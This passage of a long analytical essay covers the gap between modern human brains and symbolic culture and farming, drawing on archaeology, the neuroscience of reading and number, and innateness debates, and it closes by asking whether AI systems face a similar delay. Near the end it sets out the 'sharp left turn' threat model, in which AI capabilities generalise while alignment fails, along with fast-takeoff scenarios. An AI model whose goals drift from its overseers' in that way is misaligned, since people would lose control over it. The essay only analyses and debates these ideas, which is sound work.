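Only seven kinds of symbolic object had a durable part and no traded materials. The Hadza had baboon-knuckle beads and ostrich-eggshell beads. The G//ana had an eggshell headband, waistband and necklace, and a dancing rattle containing bits of eggshell that an archaeologist would probably not recognise. The Mbuti had a ritual trumpet of ivory or antelope horn, though they more often made it from wood.

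Much of what would disappear is elaborate. The Mbuti decorated bark cloth with intricate geometric designs. The Hadza made beads from twigs, tubers and acacia pods, and their children made dolls from unfired clay. Hadza burials would be hard to identify too, because the Hadza sometimes left the dead in a shallow hollow or pulled a hut down over the body.

Tools used to make other things had a 17 to 41 percent chance of including a durable part, compared with only 1 or 2 percent for clothing. If people had invented scrapers and decorated cloaks in the same century, archaeologists would probably date the scrapers much earlier. Some of the apparent progress from practical tools to symbolic objects could therefore come from differences in decay.

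The Mbuti are a convincing example of a people who could leave almost no trace in the symbolic record. The other two examples are less convincing, because both peoples had made ostrich-eggshell beads, which Klein accepts as evidence of modern behaviour. Stibbard-Hawkes replies that such beads are hard to invent, that ostriches live only in some places, and that people can make beads from seeds instead. These points are true, but by his own figures two of the three peoples would have left durable beads.

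The inventories also count kinds of object, not how many of each people made. A single necklace may contain many beads, and people who wore such necklaces for a thousand years would leave behind a great many. Stibbard-Hawkes acknowledges this limit, and also that his data cover at most 80 years while archaeological sites can span millennia. Capable people might go without durable symbols for a century but reinvent them every few thousand years.

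He answers with the example of Australia and nearby islands. People reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago, yet they left fewer early symbolic objects than people in Europe did. He admits that archaeologists keep finding more evidence of ochre and shell ornaments there. His research greatly weakens conclusions drawn from a single site or region about what people could do, but it does much less to explain an absence across a whole continent for 100,000 years.

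### The commentaries and the reply

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 21 commentaries alongside Stibbard-Hawkes's article, and most supported it. Yotam Ben-Oren, Erella Hovers and their colleagues went further, arguing that people with modern minds might make no symbolic objects, not even perishable ones. In their models, a population's stock of techniques can grow or collapse by chance, even if its members' abilities and surroundings stay the same.

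Lluís Barceló-Coblijn thought that the Mbuti's abilities were at least partly visible in their twisted cords, the repeating diamonds on their bark cloth and the music they play on sets of 12 to 15 pipes, with one man to each pipe. An archaeologist would find none of these things. But Barceló-Coblijn also noted that the engraved ochre from Blombos has a similar diamond pattern, and concluded that the capacity to make such patterns is at least 75,000 years old, a minimum age that is hard to dispute.

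In *Inferences from absences* (2025), the philosopher Kim Sterelny considered when absence counts as evidence. One of his examples was hafting, fixing a stone head to a handle. Hafted tools are so useful that people who could make them probably would. Sterelny therefore thought that their absence would be evidence that *Homo heidelbergensis* lacked the capacity.

In *Hominin cognition* (2025), his reply to the commentaries, Stibbard-Hawkes answered Sterelny that inventions look obvious only in hindsight. He cited a review that found five recent societies that had lost the ability to make fire and not reinvented it. Sterelny's principle is still a good one, because *q* in the formula above should be higher for a useful stone tool than for a bead, which makes the tool's absence stronger evidence. But the loss of fire-making shows that *q* can be well below one even for something extremely useful.

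The sharpest disagreement was about what to assume when evidence is lacking. Stibbard-Hawkes proposed that researchers treat every member of the genus *Homo* as having capacities comparable to ours until someone shows otherwise. Matteo Bedetti and Colin Allen objected that brain size and the range of human behaviour had increased together over millions of years, and that a species sometimes leaves no trace of a behaviour because it wasn't capable of it. Grüning (2025) complained that Stibbard-Hawkes offered no practical method for making claims about past minds.

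Stibbard-Hawkes replied that his proposal was a standard for testing claims, not a statement of what he believed. He thinks early members of our genus probably had different minds from ours. He illustrated the difference between the standard and his beliefs with his own research on schooling and eyesight among the Hadza. It found no clear sign that schooling harmed distance vision, but he still expected some harm, because his sample was small and larger studies elsewhere had found harm.

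His example also shows the weakness of the proposal. A small or poor sample rarely overturns any starting assumption, and evidence about ancient minds is nearly always poor. Researchers could therefore keep assuming that early people had modern minds for the same bad reason that they once kept assuming primitive ones. Estimating how probable the evidence would be on each view, even roughly, is better than arguing about which view to assume by default.

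### What Neanderthals add

Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of ice-age *Homo sapiens*, so what they made helps show what brains of that size can do. Stibbard-Hawkes cites evidence that they processed ochre at least 200,000 years ago, made glue from birch bark and twisted fibres into cord. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* adds pierced beads and burials. Dots and hand stencils in Spanish caves may be more than 64,800 years old. That would be too early for *Homo sapiens* in Spain and would suggest that Neanderthals made them, but other researchers reject the dates.

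Archaeologists may also judge Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* by different standards. The commentator Blessing observed that they often dismiss the kinds of objects at Neanderthal sites that they once accepted as signs of modern behaviour at *Homo sapiens* sites. Still, *Expanding the causal menu* finds enough agreement that the two species differed in their technology and symbols, at least in how common or developed these were.

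If Neanderthals used symbols, the capacity either came from an ancestor they shared with modern humans, which lived more than 500,000 years ago, or evolved twice. If they didn't, a brain of modern size is not enough to produce symbolic objects. Their brains may have been wired differently, or they may have lacked the necessary culture or contact with other groups.

Neither result would show that brain size is unimportant, because comparing species with brains of the same size can show only that something else matters. Finding out what size contributes requires comparing species with different brain sizes. *Homo naledi*, a southern African species with a brain less than half the size of ours, would be a better test. Its discoverers claim that it buried its dead and engraved rock between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. Bedetti and Allen consider the evidence weak, as do several other researchers.

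The absence of Neanderthal farming adds nothing to the comparison, since they died out long before anyone farmed.

### How old cumulative culture is

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people improve over generations until no one could reinvent it alone. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) tried to date its beginning by counting the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. They compared these counts with those for tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by random blows. By about 600,000 years ago, the stone tools were clearly more complex than those in the comparison groups, so Paige and Perreault inferred that toolmakers were building on what earlier generations had learned.

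The inference depends on how well the number of steps measures what one person could invent. Claudio Tennie and others have argued that individuals could reinvent many early stone tools without copying anyone's method. Sterelny (2023) argues in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* that making a handaxe is a skill rather than a fixed recipe, because every stone has its own shape and breaks in its own way. A long series of blows might therefore reflect years of practice with a few basic moves, and not a procedure that grew longer over generations.

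Counting the steps needed to make a stone tool could also make cumulative culture look more recent than it is. Sterelny notes that foragers often recognise hundreds or even thousands of plants. Nobody could discover all the facts behind this knowledge alone, though an observant person could discover any one of them. This knowledge is therefore cumulative too, but it doesn't add steps to toolmaking.

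Paige and Perreault's date seems to conflict with Scerri and Will's view that people took many millennia to reach the critical mass for the "ratchet effect", by which each generation builds on the last. The model of *r* and *b* described earlier can reconcile them. If *r* + *b* stayed a little below one, people would make tools that no individual could invent, yet their technology could stay the same for 100,000 years. Culture may have passed the limits of individual invention 600,000 years ago, but begun to grow without an obvious limit only much later.

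### Why the interval before farming remains

If symbolic behaviour emerged gradually, the time between modern brain size and the first symbolic objects is much shorter or disappears, depending on which objects count as symbolic. The table measures the time from 315,000 years ago, the average date for Jebel Irhoud, to the first farming in south-west Asia 11,500 years ago.

| First accepted sign of symbolic behaviour | Years ago | Years after Jebel Irhoud | Years before farming |
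|---|---|---|---|
| Ochre use, Kenya | 295,000 | 20,000 | 283,500 |
| Pierced shell beads, north Africa | 142,000 | 173,000 | 130,500 |
| Engraved ochre, Blombos | 75,000 | 240,000 | 63,500 |
| Art and ornaments that Klein accepts | 50,000 | 265,000 | 38,500 |

If ochre is taken as the sign of symbolic behaviour, the gap after Jebel Irhoud is smaller than the standard error of the fossils' date, so there may have been no delay before symbolic behaviour. But an earlier date for symbolic behaviour shortens the gap in the third column and lengthens the gap in the fourth by the same amount. The two always add up to 303,500 years, the time between the first modern-sized brains and the first farms.

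Poor preservation is also much less likely to explain why farming appears so late. Farmers leave charred grain, storage pits and the bones of their animals, and cultivation gradually changes the plants.

The late start of farming in New Guinea shows that, for at least the last 40,000 years of the interval, people could have the capacity to farm without farming. No comparable evidence exists for people 200,000 years ago, who might have had the same unused capacity or might have lacked part of it.

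## What reading and arithmetic show about learning and built-in structure

Nobody can test what people 200,000 years ago could have learned, and the delay happened only once, while population, climate and knowledge were all changing. Reading offers a partial substitute, because it also appeared late in human history but can be studied in living people. Researchers can compare adults who did and didn't learn to read, or scan the same child before and after the first lessons.

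People have been writing for about 5,300 years, or a little over 200 generations, and for most of that time very few of them could read. Even in 1820, probably only about one adult in eight could. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) concludes that the brain's reading circuits cannot have evolved for reading. The dates alone don't quite prove this, since the ability to digest milk as an adult also spread within a few thousand years. But many children, including children in New Guinea and Aboriginal Australia, learn to read even though their ancestors had no writing until the last century or two, so natural selection can't have prepared their families for it.

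Reading is therefore the kind of ability that puzzled Wallace, one that people had long before they had any use for it. Because reading is certainly learned, researchers can also use it to see what a learned skill looks like in an adult brain.

### Old circuits for a new skill

In people who can read, a small patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds more strongly to written words than to other images. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. It lies in almost the same place in all readers, whatever script they read, so it looks like an organ for reading.

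The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen explained this with their neuronal recycling hypothesis. They argued that a new cultural skill has to take over part of an older brain system. *A cultural side effect* quotes their requirement that the older system be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to change its use. The circuits that recognise objects suit reading well because they can already identify a shape when its size or position changes.

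In this general form, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. A referee for *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* suggested that a useful theory of recycling should allow for inventions that don't involve it. The reply was that every cultural invention must involve recycling, by definition. But the hypothesis makes some predictions that could fail. People everywhere should use much the same brain areas for a given skill, and the new skill may compete for space with what those areas did before.

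Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten couldn't read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly their word area responded to writing, and reading skill accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in its response to strings of letters. The relationship also held among people who had never been to school, so it required neither schooling nor learning to read in childhood. Spoken instructions produced similar brain activity in every group, which makes it unlikely that the illiterate adults had misunderstood the task.

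The evidence for competition was weaker. The word area responded less to faces in literate adults than in illiterate adults of similar social and economic status, but the trend across all 63 people was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The places that responded most strongly to faces hadn't changed, and only the surrounding cortex had become less responsive.

Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. Repeated scans of the same children can show what a child's word area did before the child learned to read, which comparisons between different adults can't. Responses to words appeared within months, mostly in spots that had responded weakly to tools. These spots kept responding to tools but came to respond more strongly to words. Reading therefore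 seems to use cortex that isn't yet firmly specialised, rather than displacing an established specialisation. With only ten children, the exact history of each spot is uncertain, but the rapid change is hard to attribute to anything except learning.

Adults can make similar progress. Scientific American's *For the Illiterate Adult, Learning to Read Produces Enormous Brain Changes* describes women in northern India who reached about a first-grade reading level after six months of lessons.

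### Connections that come before reading

Many parts of the brain process shapes, so recycling alone doesn't explain why reading uses this particular patch. In 2016, Zeynep Saygin and her colleagues tested whether a patch's connections to the rest of the brain determine what it later does. They scanned children at age five, before the children could read, and again at eight.

In 14 children scanned at age five, the brain area that would later respond to words responded no more strongly to letters than to faces or invented letters, although a neighbouring area already responded more strongly to faces. For 11 children, the researchers also had scans of the bundles of nerve fibres that link parts of the brain. They used data from ten of these children to model how connections at five related to responses to words at eight, then used the model to predict the eleventh child's responses.

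The predictions matched the real responses with a score of 0.47, which at this level is close to an ordinary correlation. Predictions from the other children's average response to words scored only 0.26. The predicted word area was on average 1.3 millimetres from the real one. The children's own connections therefore predicted where their word area would appear better than other children's word areas did, though the sample was small and nobody had altered the connections to test their effect.

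Five-year-olds have also had years of practice with speech and pictures, which might have shaped these connections. Li, Osher and colleagues therefore examined newborns within a week of birth (*Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, 2020). Activity in the future word area rose and fell with activity in the language regions more closely than activity in neighbouring visual areas did. Newborns have heard speech in the womb, but they have never seen a word, so reading can't have created this link.

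Reading probably strengthens the connection between the brain's word area and Broca's area, a region important for speech. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that a distinctive link between the two appeared at about six, when reading lessons usually begin, and kept strengthening until at least the age of 20. Genes may provide a rough route between vision and language that later experience develops.

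Blind readers provide further evidence that connections matter. Lior Reich and colleagues (2011) found that people blind from birth use much the same patch to read Braille as sighted readers use to read print, so its role in their reading can't come from years of looking at letters.

Reading therefore supports the idea that a general learner with an innate wiring plan would use the same areas of cortex in almost everybody. So a skill's fixed location in the cortex is poor evidence that the skill itself is innate.

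### What baboons and pigeons can learn

If reading uses an old visual system, other primates might be able to do some of the visual part of reading without language. Grainger, Dufau and colleagues (2012), in *Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)*, tested this with six baboons that could use touch screens whenever they liked. On each trial, a baboon saw four letters and touched one shape if they formed an English word and another if they didn't. It got wheat for a correct answer.

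The researchers introduced words one at a time and repeated them, but rarely repeated the non-words. After about six weeks, the baboons had learned between 81 and 308 words and were answering with nearly 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They had done more than memorise the words. They were less likely to reject a new word than a new non-word and, like people, made more mistakes with non-words that resembled familiar words.

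The task was easier than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen words with common pairs of letters and non-words with rare ones. Other researchers doubt that the baboons were using letters at all. *A Visual-Familiarity Account of Evidence for Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)* simulates each baboon's training and finds that general visual familiarity could explain the results. But *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* reports that artificial networks modelled on primate vision learned to represent letters in order when trained on the same material.

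Under either explanation, the baboons learned a skill they had not evolved for. The skill may not require a primate brain. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes four pigeons that learned 26 to 58 words in the same way and did about as well as the baboons on new words. This makes it more likely that the task relies on general visual learning rather than on some special feature of primate vision.

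None of these animals could read, since the words had no sounds or meanings for them. People learning to read have language, a brain that connects it to vision, and teachers. The experiments suggest that the visual part of reading needs little that is specifically human.

### Approximate and exact number

Arithmetic also seems to build on an older ability. People and many animals can judge roughly which of two groups is larger without counting. Their accuracy depends mainly on the ratio between the two numbers, so comparing 9 with 10 is about as hard as comparing 90 with 100.

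Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) studied this ability among the Mundurukú, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon who have no number words beyond about five. They tested 55 Mundurukú speakers and 10 French speakers. The Mundurukú did almost as well as the French at comparing or roughly adding large groups of dots, even if they had never been to school. In an exact subtraction task, participants watched dots enter a can and some of them leave, then said how many remained. The French were nearly always right, while the Mundurukú made more mistakes as the starting number rose.

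A standard model shows why approximation can't simply turn into exact arithmetic. If someone compares *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, the chance of a mistake is

Φ(−|*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²))),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value, and *w* measures how imprecise the person's sense of number is. For the Mundurukú, *w* was about 0.17. They should therefore be wrong about 0.4 percent of the time with 10 against 20, but 33 percent of the time with 9 against 10. Reducing *w* to the French participants' 0.12 still leaves an error rate of about 27 percent. Nobody could keep accounts with such a system, however well it worked for choosing the fuller fruit tree.

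Counting words seem to help people keep track of exact quantities. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) tested the Pirahã, another Amazonian people, whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã could match a row of objects one for one while it was in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. They apparently understood exact equality but had no convenient way to remember exact quantities.

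The Mundurukú and Pirahã may also have had little need for exact numbers. To help separate the effect of need from that of language, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language. These adults had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted. They held up fingers to communicate numbers, but often held up the wrong number for groups of more than three. Living in a society that uses exact numbers was not enough for them to communicate larger numbers reliably without a learned list of counting words or signs.

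Dehaene's account of reading extends to these results. According to *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, all primates may have inherited a system for approximate number in a fold near the top of the brain, which people then adapt for symbolic arithmetic. Nativists, who attribute much of the mind's content to genes, can point out that babies a few days old match the number of objects they see to the number of sounds they hear, if the numbers differ enough. But artificial networks trained for other visual tasks also develop responses to number. A sense of quantity could therefore be a by-product of learning to see, although newborns have had very little time to learn from seeing.

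Exact arithmetic varies so much between cultures that *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* concludes that innate systems alone can't explain it. Although genes may well supply the sense that 20 is more than 10, people have to learn that 7 times 8 is 56.

### A language that children made

Speech differs from reading and arithmetic because hearing children in every known society learn to talk without lessons. Deaf children who grow up among signers learn to sign in the same way. It is much harder to find out what children would do if nobody around them had a language they could learn.

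Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language under conditions close to such an experiment. Most had lived with hearing families and communicated by improvised gestures until 1977, when a school in Managua brought about 50 of them together. Within a few years, several hundred attended it or a related vocational school. Their teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish and lip-reading. In the playground and on the bus, the children combined their gestures into a shared system, which younger arrivals then learned and made more regular.

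Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) studied how Nicaraguan Sign Language changed by asking 30 deaf signers, who had entered the community at different times, to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while they told the story showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the earliest signers usually did much the same. Later arrivals more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down, signs they could then reuse in other sentences. The older signers had given them few examples of this, so the children were adding structure as they learned.

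Nativists such as Steven Pinker consider this some of the best evidence that children have an instinct for language. It also fits Chomsky's view that every language is built on an innate operation for combining words. Nothing comparable has happened with writing. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, took about a dozen years to invent a script for his language, even though he already knew that other people wrote. Thousands of Cherokee then learned it within a few years, so learning to read was far easier than inventing writing.

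According to the learning-based interpretation, the Nicaraguan children created a language because they had a strong wish to communicate, many partners and a general ability to find reusable parts in what they saw. Each group could also learn from the previous group's signs. A child with a whole grammar built in should have needed less help, but deaf people isolated from one another don't develop a full language, even over a lifetime.

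Starting age matters more for learning a first language than for learning to read. Nicaraguans who joined the signing community as young children became more fluent than those who joined as teenagers, even after many years of practice. Adults who learn to read already have a language to connect the letters to, which may partly explain why starting age matters less for reading. But the pattern also suggests that genes set a period when children learn language especially well.

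The case is therefore strong evidence that children do more than copy what they hear or see. It is less useful for deciding whether they add innate rules of grammar or have a learning process that favours regular, reusable signs.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that AI researchers overestimate how much animals learn. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he pointed out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

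He argues from evolution that time spent learning is dangerous. If two species are equally capable as adults, but one is born with abilities that the other takes a month to learn, more of the first will survive to breed. Learning is worth the risk when surroundings change too fast for genes to adapt, or when it makes adults more capable than instinct could. Human childhood is so long that people must have gained a great deal from learning.

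Zador then asked how genes could build so much into a brain. Like Cannell, he compared the capacity of the genome, about 6 billion bits or three quarters of a gigabyte, with the brain's 10¹⁴ connections. Recording a connection means naming one of about 10¹¹ neurons, which takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 10¹¹. A full list of connections would therefore need

37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

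That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing else. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly higher than his own figures support. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), from his laboratory, gives five to six.

Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a list of them would take fewer than 60,000 bits, a tiny fraction of its genome. In a mammal, genes have to work through rules. A single rule that each neuron should connect to its four nearest neighbours could wire a grid of any size, though the grid wouldn't be very useful. Zador's team got more useful results by compressing the connections of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and then rebuilding the networks from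 the compressed versions. Some of the rebuilt networks performed almost as well as the originals before any further training.

Cannell drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same limit, but the limit is consistent with either view. Even 1 percent of the genome's capacity is 60 million bits, about as much as the text of two very long novels. That would be far too little to list the brain's connections, but ample for instructions on how to recognise a face or dig a burrow.

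Zador thinks that in people, genes provide what he calls scaffolding for recognising faces and learning language, while experience supplies the particular faces and words. One of his examples is that monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer them at first sight. But when Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised three monkeys without letting them see faces, the monkeys didn't develop the usual face areas in the brain, and they looked more at hands than at faces. So genes may not be enough to produce face areas without experience of seeing faces.

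### How much of the brain learns from scratch

Byrnes lists Zador among the researchers who discuss learning without separating the cortex from the brainstem. A foal could walk using mainly its brainstem, before its cortex had learned anything useful. Most of Zador's examples would then be compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch.

Byrnes estimates that over 90 percent of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the brain and the cerebellum about 10 percent. His estimate was 96 percent until July 2024, when he stopped counting the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the pallidum, a group of structures deep in the brain. Volume doesn't show how much each part matters. For example, a brainstem circuit that makes babies look at faces could affect everything the much larger cortex later learns.

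As evidence from newborns, Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. He would expect this, but the cortex might still contain innate knowledge before it controls the muscles. Byrnes also warns that such evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

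He also relies on the fact that the parts of the cortex that handle sight, sound, language and planning have much the same layers and cell types. A single learning method could produce all these abilities from different inputs, as similar artificial networks can learn to produce text, images or music. Recent catalogues of brain cells fit this idea, since they show the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and far less in the cortex and cerebellum. This makes sense if genes build specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem but repeat a general design in the cortex and cerebellum.

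A more technical argument concerns the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. Byrnes thinks it is largely random which neighbouring signals each cell mixes, and the equivalent cells do differ between genetically identical fruit flies. If the mixture is random, genes can't encode in advance what any particular cell's output will mean, so later cells have to learn how to use it. The argument is persuasive for the cerebellum but less so for the cortex, where the evidence for random mixing is weaker.

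A commenter with a background in neuroscience objected that cells in the visual cortex still responded to lines at particular angles in animals whose eyelids researchers had kept closed. Cells that respond best to similar angles also form regular maps, which very distantly related species share. The commenter asked why evolution would leave edge detection to be learned when edges have been visible for as long as animals have had eyes.

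Byrnes allows that the cortex may learn before birth, including from waves of activity that the retina produces without light. It might learn about edges this way. But if genes control this early learning so precisely that every animal learns the same thing before it opens its eyes, the result is hard to distinguish from innate content. And if learning in the womb can always explain findings about newborns, almost none of those findings could refute his hypothesis.

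Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. This is weaker support than he thinks, because he can assign almost any innate behaviour to the brainstem. His view that the cortex depends heavily on learning is well supported, but the stricter claim that the cortex is useless until it has learned something is still uncertain.

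### The levels of innate structure

The wiring plan has the most direct support of the three levels of innate structure. The area that will later respond to written words is connected to language regions within a week of birth, and connections at age five help predict where the area will appear. By Zador's calculation, the genome could easily hold such a plan, because the plan has to specify only rules for linking regions, not each connection.

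Innate learning rules and rewards are the simplest explanation for how the Nicaraguan children made their signs more regular and why an early start mattered so much. The evidence is less direct, because researchers can observe the language the children made but not the rules their brains used to learn it. Genes could also have given the children some specific knowledge of grammar.

Some animals inherit specific content, as the burrows of deer mice show, and people may inherit a rough sense of number. But no one inherits the alphabet or the multiplication table. The fact that people learn these doesn't show that they learn older skills, such as recognising faces, in the same way. Reading is a good test of learning because it is too new for genes to have specified, but for the same reason it is unrepresentative of abilities that selection had millions of years to shape.

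Reading shows that people can learn a specialised skill without innate content made for it, if they have suitable brain wiring and someone to teach them.

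## Whether AI systems face a similar delay

Reading gives people access to knowledge that others worked out long before. Large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, gain this access through training on much of what people have written. Early *Homo sapiens* had nothing comparable, and writers on AI have drawn three different predictions from this contrast.

Pope and Cannell think the human jump came from culture, and they don't expect a similar one in AI because AI training already uses human culture. Ruthenis thinks current models lack part of the architecture that general intelligence needs. If someone finds the missing part, a system that has it could use everything people already know, so it would skip the delay. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, thinks language models have inherited human culture but have none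 of their own, and that this holds them back.

### Pope's case against a second jump

Pope was answering Soares, who described the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares predicted that AI systems would start to work well in areas far from their training, which would let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expected their alignment to fail at that point. Part of his reasoning was that the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans in any field, but nothing similar corrects bad goals. Humans, for example, came to understand reproduction and then invented contraception.

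Pope argued that evolution left an enormous amount of learning unused, because nearly everything animals learned died with them. In Pope's view, AI developers have no comparable unused learning to draw on, because they put most of their computation into one large model rather than training millions of small learners and deleting them. They do train many new models from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before.

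A short calculation supports him. If each model uses ten times as much computation as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the latest one. Reusing all their training perfectly would add only 11 percent. If each model uses three times as much as its predecessor, reuse would add 50 percent. Pope put the hidden reserve in the human case at a factor of about a billion.

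He also cited research on systems in which one learning process runs inside another, as a brain's learning does inside evolution. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance, so developers seem to have little reason to copy evolution's arrangement.

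*A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises Pope's view by comparing current AI training to a single, continuous lifetime. The comparison fits training better than use. A model working on a long task can learn from its mistakes while they remain in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When the task ends, this learning is usually lost unless someone has saved it, and the next copy starts with the same connection strengths as before. Pope described a similar waste in animals.

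The reserve is probably far smaller than evolution's. If a developer spends as much computation on running its models as on training them, learning from every run would at most double the computation that contributes to lasting knowledge. But computation is a crude measure of knowledge, because a few saved discoveries could matter more than a lot of routine work. Brain updates were a similarly crude measure in Pope's comparison of culture with evolution.

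Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought AI systems might speed up AI research, or might deliberately collect new data to improve their own abilities. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and easier to study in advance. He also expected the gains to be less general, because a system would need new data for each new area.

He conceded that both processes vaguely resemble human culture, so his conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. AI systems may not jump for the same reason humans did, but they could still have a jump of their own. Human progress sped up after farming began and again after industrialisation, so inheriting a culture doesn't rule out further acceleration.

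A commenter on Pope's essay doubted that learning without human examples would produce a jump by itself, because developers would keep using human data unless it ran out or the new method was much more efficient. The commenter added that a sudden improvement in efficiency could cause a fast takeoff with either kind of learning.

Pope was also more optimistic than Soares about alignment. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. But people made those advances, and many of them only made training cheaper or more stable. They are weak evidence about a system that has moved into fields where nobody has tested its goals.

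### Whether a new architecture would skip the delay

In his discussion with Cannell, Ruthenis accepted that AI systems won't make a sharp left turn by slowly building up a culture, because people already provide them with one. He thought this made matters worse, because an AI system with the right architecture would have whole libraries to learn from, so its abilities could rise much faster than those of the first people with general intelligence, who had little to learn from one another.

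Cannell denied that anything important was missing. He thought researchers had known most of the necessary architecture for decades, and that the remaining improvements would mainly make systems more efficient. He regarded the human transition to cumulative culture as something that happens only once, and AI systems start after it has happened.

The delay can't settle this disagreement, because it may show how long people with suitable brains took to build up knowledge, but not whether current AI designs are suitable. Ruthenis's prediction also assumes that a new system could learn what it needs from written records, but some skills, such as making a handaxe, take practice. A new kind of system might learn chemistry from books in a day and still need months of laboratory work to become a good chemist.

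### Karpathy and Patel on machine culture

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy. Patel said that people seem to have had modern minds 60,000 years ago but began farming only 10,000 years ago, and spent the 50,000 years in between building a "cultural scaffold". He suggested that AI systems get this scaffold without having to build it, because developers can train each model on the same text as the last, or on another model's output.

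Those are roughly Renfrew's dates. They suit the argument better than the full delay does, because a change in innate ability is less likely to explain what happened so recently.

Karpathy answered "Yes and no". He thought language models had no equivalent of people inventing writing and passing notes to one another. The simplest machine culture would be a giant scratchpad that a model edits for itself as it reads and works. He also asked why one model couldn't write a book for other models, which might find it inspiring or shocking.

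Karpathy's second suggestion was self-play, in which a system improves by competing with itself. The Go program AlphaGo became very strong this way. One language model could set harder and harder problems for another to solve. He said he had seen no convincing example of either idea. He blamed the models' immaturity, comparing them to gifted children with perfect memories who don't really know what they are doing.

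In *Absolute Zero* (May 2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to set itself programming problems and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. Developers have also built many systems that save notes and procedures from one task for use in the next. It is less clear whether these notes will grow into something like a culture.

Pope and Karpathy could both be right, since inheriting a culture is different from adding to one. But if Karpathy is right, Pope's conclusion is less secure, because AI systems that started to build on one another's discoveries would be making the kind of transition Pope thought they had already made.

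### What Byrnes thinks Pope left out

Byrnes replied to Pope in January 2025. He asked his readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although nobody had given them any new data. Byrnes thought that progress of this kind needs three ingredients:

1. People have to generate ideas and pass them on.
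2. They have to select the better ideas.
3. They have to keep building on the ideas they have selected, without any fixed limit.

Pope's argument concerned the first ingredient. Humans pass on far more than other animals do, and language models can absorb much of it. Byrnes thought Pope had neglected the other two, though Pope had touched on selection elsewhere, noting that a system can teach itself only if it is better at judging its answers than at producing them. Byrnes added that people's judgement also improves. Mathematicians get better at recognising promising ideas, and for most of history they did so without software to check their proofs.

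Selection can rely on outside evidence or on a sense of what is plausible. A chess program can use outside evidence because the rules determine who has won, but no comparable rules settle questions in law, military strategy or moral philosophy. Byrnes admitted that a critic who said these fields have made little progress would have a point. But he thought judgement matters even where evidence is plentiful, because someone has to decide which experiments to do and what their results mean. Some scientists have learned much more than others from the same number of measurements.

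Byrnes complained that language models didn't select ideas in a way that accumulates. He didn't claim that they have no judgement. A person who notices a mistake can permanently drop a belief, and the next edition of a textbook can leave out an error. Models publicly available in January 2025 could correct themselves within a context window, but the correction didn't last. He warned that AI was moving so fast that this might soon change.

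His three ingredients also help explain why the human delay may be a poor guide to AI. If Henrich is right, early people could invent useful things and recognise which of them worked, but small groups often lost these inventions. Computers can easily store a discovery and copy it exactly, but their weak point may be judging which discoveries are worth keeping.

### Agents that learn from earlier generations

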